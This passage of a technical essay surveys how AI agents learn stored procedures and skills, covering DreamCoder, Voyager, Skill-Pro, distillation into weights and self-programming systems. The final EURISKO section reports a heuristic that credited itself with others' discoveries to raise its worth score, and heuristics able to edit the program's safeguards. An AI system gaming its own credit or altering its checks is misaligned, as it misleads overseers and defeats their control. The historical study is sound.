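Compiled rules can skip internal steps such as a memory lookup, but not steps that get new information from outside the agent. The repair agent still has to run the test, because it can't know the result in advance. Compilation mainly adds speed. It doesn't reach conclusions that the slower reasoning could not have reached, but when time is short, the added speed can let the agent complete tasks it otherwise couldn't.

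A compiled rule also preserves any mistake in the reasoning behind it. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that chunking summarises inductive steps as well as deductive ones, so a guess that went beyond the evidence becomes part of the rule. If the agent wrongly concluded that logs always name the failing line, it will act on that belief without repeating the reasoning that led to it.

### Saving what several solutions share

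Chunking can save a rule after a single problem, before there is any evidence that the agent will need it again. A system can use compression to decide whether a procedure is worth keeping. Suppose several programs, each 10 symbols long, contain the same 6-symbol fragment. The system could store the fragment once in a library and replace it in each program with a 1-symbol call. Each program would shrink to 5 symbols, but the library would grow by 6.

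| Programs that use the fragment | Total without a library | Total with a library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 + 15 = 21 |

Storing a fragment of length f as a procedure, with calls of length c, saves space when the fragment is used more than f / (f − c) times. For a 6-symbol fragment with 1-symbol calls, this threshold is 6/5, so two uses are enough. Calls get longer when a procedure needs inputs. If each call took 4 symbols, the same fragment would need more than three uses.

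DreamCoder, a program-writing system, built its library on this principle. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, designed it to alternate between "waking" and two kinds of "sleep". While awake, it searches for short programs that solve the tasks it has, such as sorting a list. In the abstraction phase of sleep, it looks for the library that minimises

length of the library + length of all the solutions when rewritten with that library

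where a program's length depends on how improbable it is, so common functions are cheap to call. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on solved tasks and invented ones to guess which functions a new task will need.

DreamCoder rewrites its solutions because the structure they share is often hidden. One early solution doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number, but their original code obscured what they had in common. After rewriting, both contained an instruction to apply some operation to every element, which programmers call "map", and DreamCoder added map to its library. The programs in this example could be rewritten in about 10¹⁴ ways, but a compact representation let DreamCoder search them in minutes.

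DreamCoder then built new functions from the ones it had learned. It learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and sorted lists by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With this library, the sorting program needed only 5 function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program can be written in the starting language, but it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need over 10⁷² years to find it.

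A bigger library also makes search harder in one respect, because there are more functions to try at every step. The difficulty is roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With 10 functions, a 12-call program is one of 10¹² possibilities. If 10 more functions shorten it to 5 calls, there are only 20⁵, or 3.2 million. But a task that gains nothing from the new functions still needs 12 calls, and its possibilities grow about 4,000-fold, to 20¹². The neural network reduces this extra searching by steering the search away from functions unlikely to help.

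So DreamCoder needs parameter learning to make its procedures findable, and Ellis and colleagues found that it solved fewer new tasks without the network. It also beat versions that saved whole solutions instead of the pieces they shared. On a set of text-editing problems, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. (Confusingly, Ellis and colleagues call the library "declarative" knowledge and the network "procedural", although the library holds the methods that programs call.)

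These results came from tasks with checkable answers, and people had usually chosen the starting language to suit the tasks. When DreamCoder started with little more than the basic operations of 1959 Lisp, it took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

### Skills that a language model writes for itself

A language model can often write a plausible program at the first attempt, so it avoids most of this search. Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built to play Minecraft, was an early demonstration. It ran on GPT-4 with frozen weights and learned like this:

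1. GPT-4 proposes a task that is slightly beyond what the agent has done so far.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with relevant skills from the library in its prompt.
3. The game runs the program and reports errors and events, for example that two planks are missing.
4. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task succeeded and suggests a correction if it didn't.
5. A successful program enters the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

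Voyager stores each program in its library under an embedding of the program's description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To find skills for a new task, Voyager drafts a suggestion for solving it, embeds the suggestion together with feedback from the game, and retrieves the five closest matches. The description thus serves as the skill's starting condition, and the skill stops when its program finishes.

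To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds it needed over three attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's skill library helped with every task, although Voyager could usually succeed without it. AutoGPT, a different agent, solved none of the tasks without the library but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it. Skills stored in a library are easier to add to another agent than skills learned in an agent's weights.

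Voyager discovered 73% fewer different items without its check on whether a task had succeeded, and 93% fewer when tasks came in random order. The check also made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

Voyager had no systematic way to improve or remove the skills it had saved. Skill-Pro, originally called ProcMEM, does both, again with frozen weights. After a batch of games, a language model reviews the records of each skill in use and suggests changes to when the skill starts, what steps it follows and when it stops. Mi and colleagues call these suggestions "semantic gradients" because, like gradients, they indicate a direction for improvement, though they are ordinary text. The model then looks for suggestions that recur across the batch and writes several candidate versions of the skill.

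In one game of Mastermind, for example, the agent had to find a secret four-digit code. It kept repeating earlier guesses, and the game ended on one of these repeats with three digits in the right place. The suggested change was to keep a list of past guesses, check every new guess against it, and replace any repeat with an untried guess that fitted the feedback. By the last guess, the feedback had left only one possible code, 3516, so following this procedure exactly would have won the game.

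A candidate must next pass a gate, which borrows its formula from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The gate doesn't play any new games. It goes back over the actions in the old records and averages

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The advantage, A, is the reward that followed the action minus a running average of rewards. The ratio ρ is the model's probability of taking that action with the candidate in its prompt, divided by its probability with the old skill. The clip keeps ρ within a narrow range, so a candidate can't get a very high score by drastically changing the agent's behaviour.

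Suppose the record has one good action with A = 0.4 and one bad action with A = −0.4, and ε is 0.2. The candidate raises the probability of the good action from 20% to 30%, so ρ is 1.5. The clip lowers this to 1.2, and the action contributes 0.48. The candidate also cuts the probability of the bad action from 20% to 10%, so ρ is 0.5. The clip raises this to 0.8, and the action contributes −0.32, the lower of the unclipped product (−0.2) and the clipped one (−0.32). The average of the two contributions is 0.08, which is positive, so the candidate passes. If several candidates pass, the one with the highest score enters the library.

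The gate takes little compute, but its score reflects only how much more or less likely the candidate makes actions from the old records, so it misses good actions that the agent has never tried. It also has a flaw that Mi and colleagues don't discuss. An exact copy of the old skill has ρ = 1 throughout, so its score is the average advantage, which is positive whenever the batch went better than the running average. A positive score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than they take it to be. A better test would require the candidate to outscore the old skill on the same records.

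Skill-Pro keeps a running score for each skill, based on how much better than average the agent does while using it. When the library is over its size limit, Skill-Pro deletes duplicates and skills with a score of zero or less, then the lowest-scoring ones if the library is still too large. As the agent improves, the average rises, so a skill that used to be good enough may be deleted.

Average scores in Mastermind show how much each part contributed:

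| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 0.39 |
| The initial skills, never changed | 0.48 |
| Full Skill-Pro | 0.61 |
| Skill-Pro without the gate | 0.45 |
| Skill-Pro deleting the oldest skills instead of the worst | 0.44 |

Over 40% of the gain came from the skills the agent started with. Without the gate, or without deletion by score, learning did no better than leaving those skills unchanged. Scores varied widely (standard deviations around 0.2), so the small differences at the bottom of the table may be due to chance.

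The final library held about eight skills in 816 tokens, while the rival memory systems stored between 40,000 and 392,000 tokens. One of those rivals did slightly better at the hardest level of Mastermind. The skills, learned by a 9-billion-parameter model, also raised the average score of a different 32-billion-parameter model from 0.50 to 0.62. Skill-Pro improved its library, but the prompts that diagnose and rewrite skills stayed fixed, as did the gate.

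### Keeping a library usable

A saved procedure may stop working when a tool, a website or the base model changes, and nothing in its text will show this. Li therefore argues that agents should be able to rerun the test a procedure passed before it was saved, which means keeping a record of that test and of the evidence for the procedure.

The errors a test can catch depend on the form of the procedure. An agent can test code by running it, but code that passes one test may still fail elsewhere. Written advice usually needs a language model as judge, which can check more than running code can, but a flawed procedure can pass more easily. SkillGen, one of the systems in Li's survey, compares results with and without a skill and counts both the failures the skill repairs and the new ones it causes. If a debugging method fixes six bugs but spoils four repairs that used to succeed, its net benefit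 is two repairs.

Two experiments that Li collects support Skill-Pro's finding that checking is important. When researchers removed the verifier from CoEvoSkills, its success rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1%. SkillWeaver, a web agent, did worse on its hardest tasks with unpractised and unverified skills than with no skill library. Each result comes from a single system, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

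Retrieval can fail even when every procedure in the library is sound, because a method described in similar wording may not help. For example, a note about slow tests may closely match a bug report about a timeout whose real cause is a wrong password. Skill-Pro can rank the closest matches by the reward it expects from each. With around 80,000 skills to choose from, SkillRouter had to search their full text because names and short descriptions were not enough.

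Repairs are riskier when procedures call one another. Changing the behaviour of DreamCoder's filter function could break the procedures for finding the largest element, finding the nth largest and sorting. An edit that keeps the same inputs and outputs is safer than a complete rewrite, but it can still introduce an error. Another system in the survey, PSN, makes structural changes provisionally and reverses them if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. It can reverse them only because it keeps the old versions.

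A system that deletes procedures needs a criterion for which ones to keep. Soar can forget learned rules that it rarely uses, while Skill-Pro evaluates each skill by how well the agent performs with it. Soar's criterion could remove a method for recovering a corrupted database that might be needed only once a year, whereas Skill-Pro's would probably keep it because it saves weeks of work when used. Some libraries quarantine a doubtful skill before deciding whether to delete it, so the agent stops using it but can restore it if later evidence supports it.

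## How far the two kinds of learning really differ

The repair agent's debugging method could be stored in a file or learned by the base model during training. Some researchers don't separate the two. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) uses "procedural memory" for any lasting record of how to perform tasks, from written templates to trained neural networks. If the two can't be separated in hard cases, procedure learning is not a distinct route to self-improvement.

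### An algorithm inside the weights

A network's weights can contain a step-by-step method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They gave it solved sums but no method, then worked out from its weights the method it had learned.

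The network turns numbers into angles. It represents a as the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Moving 113 places round this circle makes k full turns, so the sum wraps around automatically. The middle of the network combines the two numbers with a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single k, however, two wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer to 100 + 20 would score 5, while the wrong answer 8 would score about −2. Deleting those five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, and deleting all the others slightly improved it.

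Training doesn't always produce this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings produce a different circuit, called "pizza" where this one is called "clock", and that one network can contain both. Weights can also contain a method that the network fails to use. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on heavily mislabelled data scored 0.40% accuracy. When the researchers extracted the angles from those networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, the idealised networks scored 95.8%.

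So a procedure differs from a trained habit because it is stored separately, not because it has steps. The addition network does only one job, so a programmer could wrap it in a function and put it in a skill library, where it would be a procedure made of weights. If a large language model contained the same circuit, tangled up with thousands of others, nothing outside the model could call it separately.

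### A skill needs something that can run it

The base model has to interpret written advice, so part of what makes such a procedure work is in the weights.

Procedures written as code depend less on the model's weights. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write skills for a simulated two-armed robot, and froze each skill once it passed an exam. They ran three of the frozen skills on new table layouts without a language model, and the robot succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts. Writing the skills still took a strong model, and for three of the seven tasks, 18 campaigns produced no skill good enough to freeze.

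Training can also improve the model that reads the saved procedures. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a method called SAGE to train Qwen2.5-32B to write and use its own skills. The model worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps, where each scenario has three similar tasks. For each task, it wrote a function, called it, and saved it if it ran without errors.

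Nobody can tell whether a function is reusable until a later task needs it, so SAGE trains on pairs of tasks from the same scenario. If the model completes the second task with a function it wrote for the first, the second attempt gets a bonus of 1 on top of its ordinary reward. The first attempt gets the same bonus if it also succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write functions that are useful later.

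Before this, the model learned to imitate successful records from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested it at each stage with its library and with an empty one:

| Training so far | Tasks, with library | Tasks, empty library | Full scenarios, with library | Full scenarios, empty library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.7% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| Imitation | 55.2% | 54.8% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
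| Imitation, then SAGE | 72.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% | 54.8% |

The untrained model completed fewer single tasks with its library than without it, although runs varied by about three points. Most of the later improvement is in the weights, since the fully trained model completes 71.4% of tasks with an empty library, twice the untrained model's rate. For the trained model, the library adds less than a point on single tasks but 6 points on full scenarios, and it cuts the average task from 16.0 steps to 12.1.

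The test also made the library easier to use, because the agent saw only functions from the scenario it was working on. When it had to find functions by comparing their embeddings, it completed 56.0% of scenarios, barely more than with no library. Matching the wording of tasks instead raised this to 60.1%.

### Examples in a prompt

Suppose the repair agent's prompt contains three bugs and their fixes, and the agent fixes a fourth bug in the same way. It has learned something without any change to its weights or the library.

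Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the examples have the same effect as a small change to the weights. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the prompt into a vector and passes it to a second network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix W. Call the vector v without the examples and v′ with them. The output would be the same if the examples were missing and W changed by

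ΔW = W(v′ − v)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

Suppose the vector is v = (1, 0) without the examples and v′ = (1, 1) with them, and W doubles the first entry and triples the second. Then Wv = (2, 0) and Wv′ = (2, 3). The formula gives a ΔW whose only nonzero entry is a 3 in the bottom left, so (W + ΔW)v is also (2, 3). ΔW is an outer product, like the one a fast weight programmer writes.

The network never computes ΔW. The equivalent change differs for every token, and it disappears when the prompt is removed. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma. Dherin and colleagues also approximated the shifting updates with one fixed "thought patch" that could replace part of a prompt.

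Learning from a prompt happens in the temporary working state, so it is neither parameter learning nor procedure learning. It becomes procedure learning if the agent saves the three solved bugs as a method it can retrieve, and parameter learning if someone adds a patch to the weights.

### Moving a method into the weights and back out

Distillation turns a procedure into a trained habit. For the repair agent, developers would take records in which it opened the debugging file and then shrank the failing input. They would remove the file's contents and every mention of opening it from the records, keep the other actions, and train the model on what was left. The model would learn to shrink inputs without reading the file.

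*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) did this with records of real use, because agents rarely opened their skills. Only 3.2% of 3.35 million records showed an agent loading a skill and then acting. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on edited records alone raised its average quality score by 54%. Another language model assigned the score by judging short continuations of old tasks, so it doesn't measure finished jobs.

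The training also had a side effect. Some skills hold things that a model can't know, such as how to use a company's private software, and the model still needed to load those. In situations that called for one, the share in which it loaded any skill fell from 50% to 13%. Mixing in records with the skills left in place brought the share back to 53% but reduced the quality gain to 43%. (The paper's abstract credits the 54% to this mixed recipe, but its detailed results give that figure to the unmixed one.)

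*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes another fault. A model working with a skill guide often mentions it, for example by writing that it is following step three of the guide and rerunning the test. If developers remove the guide from the training data but keep these mentions, they teach the model to cite guidance it can't see.

*SKILL0* (2026) avoids removing skills abruptly by withdrawing each one during training once the model no longer benefits from it. It argues that a model following a skill in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them". That is true if the learner is the model alone. Bai and colleagues treat the whole system as the learner, so they say the choice between changing weights and changing stored files is not "learning versus no learning".

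Some systems are hard to classify as either kind of learning. *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns written skills into small weight adapters that an agent can combine. Each adapter is a separate unit, like a procedure, but people can't interpret its weights. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) alternates between the two kinds of learning. It distils skills into the weights of a web agent, which lets the agent solve harder tasks. Those tasks then supply new skills for the library.

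A model can also turn a trained habit into written instructions by reading records of what an agent did and summarising the method. But the summary can contain only what the records reveal. If the repair agent is good at spotting which of forty lines looks wrong, its records will show that it went to line 23, and the instructions may just tell the next agent to find the faulty line.

### The equivalence argument

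If methods can move back and forth like this, perhaps the two kinds of learning are the same. A computer runs a neural network with a fixed program that reads the weights and multiplies matrices. We can think of the weights as a program too, which the fixed program interprets as Python interprets a Python file. Training is then one way of writing programs, and suitable new weights could give an agent anything a new procedure could.

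Conversely, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that a language model can perform any computation without a change to its weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro worked along a string of symbols and added its output to the end, so the string could grow beyond what the model can read at once. With a suitable prompt, it followed 2,027 rules for extending the string that together simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Given enough time and memory, then, both kinds of learning can reach the same computations.

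This is correct, but it shows only that suitable weights or a suitable text exist, not how hard they are to find. In Python, addition modulo 113 is `(a + b) % 113`, which a language model can write on the first attempt. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and went through that set about 10,000 times, or roughly 38 million solved sums in total, before it could reliably do the rest.

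For other abilities, parameter learning has the advantage. Nobody can write down rules for telling whether a bug report comes from an angry customer, but a network can learn to do it from labelled examples. An agent could save the instruction "check whether the customer is angry", but it would work only because the base model's weights already contain the ability.

A gradient gives a direction for billions of weights at once, whereas an agent that edits text has to guess a change and test it. But gradient descent moves in small steps, and the network has to keep working reasonably well along the way. A text edit can replace a slow method with a completely different one in a single step. This advantage comes partly from having a model choose the edits, since a model that edits its own weights directly can make jumps too.

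### Credit, combination and cost

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a procedure-learning agent, MACLA, with agents whose weights other researchers had trained. MACLA runs on Llama-2-7B, a small and old language model, with frozen weights. The model cuts the record of each past task into segments and turns each segment into a procedure with a goal, starting conditions, actions and expected results. MACLA merges near-duplicate procedures, and it obtained 187 procedures from 2,851 records of chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household.

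MACLA counts each procedure's successes and failures. The longer preprint, *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025), describes one task, putting chilled lettuce on a counter. Cooling things in a fridge had worked 10 times out of 13, and using the freezer had worked 4 times out of 10. The agent chose the fridge, and the lettuce got cold. MACLA updated the fridge's record to 11 successes out of 14 before the agent reached the counter, so the cooling would still have counted as a success if the agent had then dropped the lettuce.

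Simple training on whole attempts can't credit the steps that succeeded in a failed attempt. An agent that finds an egg and then fails to boil it gets no reward for finding it. Training with a reward for each step can give that credit, and the strongest weight-trained rival, IPR, works that way, though separate procedures make the credit easier to assign.

When several procedures repeatedly succeed in the same order, MACLA saves the sequence as a larger procedure, which can skip or repeat parts as needed. Without these larger procedures, its success rate fell from 90.3% to 78.4% on unfamiliar household tasks and by half as much on familiar ones.

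The comparison with IPR, which used the same base model, came out like this:

| | MACLA | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar | 87.2 | 70.3 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar | 90.3 | 74.7 |
| Online shopping | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| Database queries | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Reported learning cost | 0.016 GPU-hours | 44.8 GPU-hours |

The paper's claim that MACLA learns 2,800 times faster comes from the last row. MACLA built its library in 56 seconds on one consumer graphics card, while IPR trained for 5.6 hours on eight data-centre cards. But the 56 seconds don't include collecting the 2,851 records, and may not cover all the work of segmenting them. In the preprint's example, the model writes 156 tokens to segment one short record. At that rate, segmenting the full set in 56 seconds would require about 8,000 tokens a second, far more than such a card normally produces with a model this size.

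The comparison also omits the computation each agent uses when it runs. MACLA has to search its library during every task, but it can fill in a stored template instead of calling the model for each action. The lettuce task took eight actions and only two full calls to the model. A fairer comparison would probably still show a large advantage in learning speed, but the figure of 2,800 is unreliable.

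IPR's narrow wins also show where stored procedures help less. A household procedure such as "take the object from the location" fits almost any object, and 78% of MACLA's actions on familiar chores came from stored procedures. The share was 51% for database queries, because a query written for a table of customers rarely fits a table of orders. The queries were also short, so there was less to gain from looking one up.

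### Procedures that change hands

An adapter trained for one model won't fit another whose matrices have different shapes, but text can pass between them. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B a library built by the stronger GPT-4o. The smaller model's completion rate on a travel-planning test rose by 5%, and it needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. Code can transfer even more completely. Bai and colleagues let a cheap model from another family call Claude's robot skills after reading only the skills' descriptions, and 147 of 150 attempts succeeded.

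Such a library can help by supplying examples as well as stated methods. Fang and colleagues tried storing summaries ("scripts"), complete records of past successes, or both. On household test tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time without memory, 56% with scripts, 74% with complete records and 78% with both. Complete records helped more than scripts, so much of the benefit came from putting saved examples in the prompt.

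The same library can also help with one part of a task and harm another. In travel planning, GPT-4o's score for common sense rose from 71.9 to 79.9 with both kinds of memory, but its score for meeting hard constraints, such as a budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's constraint score also fell, while that of a larger Qwen model nearly doubled. A person could read all of these procedures and still be unable to predict these effects.

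An agent that learns by storing procedures can also forget them. The MACLA preprint warns that the agent's rule for freeing space in its library could delete a rarely used emergency procedure, although an archived copy would let the agent restore just that file.

### The differences that remain

| Difference | Parameter learning | Procedure learning | Matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | Weights that many behaviours share | One stored procedure | Yes. Adapters are separate units, and changing one procedure can break others that call it |
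| Credit assignment | Often one reward for a whole attempt | A record of success for each procedure | Yes. Training can also reward single steps |
| Composition | Training has to produce most combinations | One procedure can call another | Yes. Agents can combine some adapters |
| Speed of learning | Often hours of training | Often seconds or minutes once records exist | Yes. Direct weight edits can be quick, and testing a procedure can be slow |
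| Reversibility | Restoring an old copy loses everything learned since | Restoring one file leaves the rest alone | Yes. Developers can remove an adapter, and a library without old versions can't undo an edit |
| Legibility | Researchers have recovered a few small algorithms | People can read the steps | Yes. Reading the steps doesn't reveal all their effects |
| Transfer between models | Weight changes fit only compatible networks; others need new training | Text and code can move unchanged | Partly. Compatibility of the stored item is a difference in kind, but how much it helps the new model varies |

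## How a system can change its own ways of thinking

Some of an agent's stored procedures may govern how it thinks, and it can replace those like any others. How far the effects of a replacement spread depends on what the procedure controls.

### Three levels in the repair agent

The repair agent's method of shrinking a failing input is a procedure for a task. It helps with only some bugs.

A control procedure governs the agent's thinking during a task, including what it tries first and when it stops. Suppose an agent is debugging a program. Reading the log takes 1 minute and finds the fault 30% of the time, while shrinking the input takes 10 minutes and finds it 60% of the time, whatever the log showed. If the agent shrinks the input first and reads the log only when that fails, it takes an average of 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes. If it reads the log first, it takes an average of 1 + 0.7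 × 10 = 8 minutes. Both orders find 72% of the faults, so the agent can save almost a quarter of its time by reading the log first, without learning anything new about bugs.

The agent also has a procedure for making procedures, which is its instruction for writing methods down.

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) makes similar distinctions. It defines self-programming as composing a program from available actions to reach a goal, with the system using its own experience to settle the details. Learning that only adjusts a program's parameters doesn't count, because it doesn't compose a program. At the shallowest level, a system combines actions it already has, as when the repair agent works out a new debugging method. At a deeper level, it also creates new basic actions, such as a tool that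 records every value a variable takes. At the deepest level, it changes the principles by which it combines and creates actions, and may replace programs that its designers supplied.

Every such change needs a guiding procedure. If the agent rewrites its method-writing instruction, it needs a further rule for when and how to do so, and if it can rewrite that rule too, it needs another. Thórisson and colleagues note that this regress has to stop somewhere. It can end with a rule that nothing in the system can change, or with one that applies to itself. STOP, a program for improving code, is an example of the second kind, since its developers ran it on its own source code. Thórisson and colleagues also warn that extra levels make a system more flexible but less stable. Without good guiding principles, a self-programming system may do worse than an ordinary one because it has more ways to go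 wrong.

### What a system needs in order to change itself

Suppose the repair agent gives up after 20 test runs, and a different limit might be better. To change the limit well, the agent needs permission to write a new number and a record of how the old one has worked, such as how many repairs succeeded on the nineteenth run. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* argues that a program can make discoveries only in a field it can observe. A program of the early 1980s couldn't carry out experiments in molecular biology, but it could record its own running and study which of its rules had helped.

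The rule must also have a form that the agent can reason about. A written rule such as "Stop after 20 runs" is easy to read and edit, unlike a trained habit of giving up at about that point, which has no text to change. Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system can model itself more easily if it consists of small parts whose workings it can observe, because a large component hides a complicated structure. They add that a piece of a program cannot run and be edited as data at the same time unless it is duplicated. The agent therefore edits a copy of its stopping rule while the original stays in force.

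Next, it needs a way to test the new version. It could try limits of 20 and 30 on the same set of bugs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* calls for tests on tasks that the agent hasn't practised, checks that old abilities still work, separation between versions, and a way to restore the old version. Separation matters especially when the agent changes how it thinks, because an agent that has become worse at thinking may also be worse at noticing this. If its new rule is to accept the first explanation that fits, it will also accept the first one that fits its failed repairs, so an unchanged copy should judge the new version.

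*EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent framework with a simple way to undo changes. It keeps one previous version of each skill, so it can reverse an edit or a deletion. It also rejects an update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed that update. Because the framework keeps only one old version, it can't recover from a mistake discovered two revisions later.

Restoring a file doesn't always restore the system, either. If the repair agent used a bad method-writing instruction for a month, putting the old instruction back leaves that month's bad methods in the library. To find them, the agent would need a record of which instruction produced each method. The problem is harder for robots. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that rolling back software doesn't repair a damaged object.

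### Goertzel's measure of self-programming

In a 2011 paper, Goertzel questions whether editing source code is a more serious act than learning a new skill. His example is OpenCog, whose developers could write the same reasoning process either as C++ code in the system's infrastructure or as a schema, a small program in the Combo language that OpenCog could modify through learning.

To change the C++ version, OpenCog would have to load its own source code into its knowledge base, reason about it, write out a modified version and recompile itself. Goertzel described this as a plan, not an existing capability. To change the schema, it would use its ordinary procedure learning. Schemas ran more slowly and were harder to debug, but Goertzel concluded that the system would be doing fundamentally the same thing in both cases. A change that makes the reasoner look at recent evidence first has the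 same effect on its conclusions whether the code is in C++ or in a schema.

This seems right for any one change, but access to source code allows some changes that access to schemas doesn't. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, had earlier arranged a system in layers, from hardware through the operating system and the programming language to the AI program and its easily changed parts. He placed source code below schemas and expected intelligent changes to lower layers to transform a system more. An agent that can edit only schemas can change its reasoning as thoroughly as they allow, but it can't edit the interpreter that runs them to make it, say, ten times faster.

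Since the layer doesn't settle what counts as self-programming, Goertzel's 2011 measure leaves it out. For a feature x of the system and a period T,

self-programming(x, T) = amount learned about x × how critical x is to intelligence

with both factors taken over the period T. Suppose the repair agent completely reworks how it formats its reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, it has learned a lot (0.8) about a minor feature (0.1), so the product is 0.08. Then it slightly improves how it chooses which explanation of a bug to test next. That is a small amount of learning (0.2) about a central feature (0.9), and the product is 0.18, more than twice as much.

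Goertzel also suggests scoring a whole system by the average criticality of the features it learns about. For these two changes, the plain average is 0.5. The average weighted by the amount of learning is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.26. So the same agent can look strongly or weakly inclined to self-programming, depending on the weighting.

Measuring the two inputs is much harder than multiplying them. Goertzel proposes estimating the amount learned by comparing the intelligence of similar systems with and without the change. He proposes estimating criticality by how well changes in the feature predict changes in intelligence across many reasonably intelligent systems. Both methods need a measure of intelligence. His formal measure depends on how likely each combination of environment and goal is, and he says it isn't a practical test. We could count repaired bugs instead, but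 then a feature that matters only for other work would seem to have no importance.

The two factors also overlap. Goertzel defines the amount learned as the resulting gain in intelligence, so the formula comes close to counting the effect on intelligence twice. Under that definition, a minor feature will rarely score 0.8, because changes to it seldom raise intelligence much. The example works only if "amount" means something like the share of the feature that changed.

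Goertzel was ambivalent about whether self-programming is an important concept, but he thought criticality could be useful. A system that recognised its critical features could back itself up before changing them. Its designers might not know which features are critical, because a process the system invented could become more central than anything they wrote. He also left open whether a system needs special mechanisms to learn about its critical features. OpenCog was designed on the assumption that ordinary learning mechanisms would be enough, and the case for procedure learning rests on the same assumption.

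### EURISKO

Lenat had used that assumption thirty years earlier. His 1976 program AM explored mathematics with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". AM started from sets and lists, reached numbers and primes, and then stopped producing good ideas. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

EURISKO therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Its eight fields included naval fleet design and the search for heuristics that help find heuristics. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) says the system was also meant to generate new representations, control procedures and inference procedures, so the plan covered ways of thinking in general.

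EURISKO could apply heuristics to heuristics because it stored them in the same format as everything else. The journalist George Johnson describes each concept as a box with slots. The box for an energy gun in a space-war game had an "Is A" slot that listed the gun as both an offensive and a defensive weapon, and another slot that pointed to a separate box for its range. A heuristic also had slots for its conditions, its actions and its "worth", a score for how valuable it had been.

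One heuristic applied to anything EURISKO could run, including the heuristic itself. If something had produced a few good results but more than four-fifths of its results were poor, EURISKO should look for narrower versions of it. For example, if a heuristic had produced 6 good results in 50 runs, 88% of its results were poor, so EURISKO would try restricting it to the situations where it worked.

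EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In tournaments, players designed a fleet within a budget and then fought other fleets. EURISKO designed fleets, ran simulated battles between them and looked for the features that made fleets win. It settled on a large number of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, which experienced players found strange. Lenat entered this fleet in the American national tournament in 1981 and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new design.

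Lenat had worked with the program throughout, discarding bad ideas and steering it towards promising ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO about 40%. The victories therefore show what the two could do together. They provide little evidence about self-improvement, because nobody entered a rival fleet designed by a version of EURISKO that couldn't edit its heuristics.

One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it shared the credit though it had discovered nothing. Safeguards were hard to add, because heuristics that could edit EURISKO's code could edit the safeguards too. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

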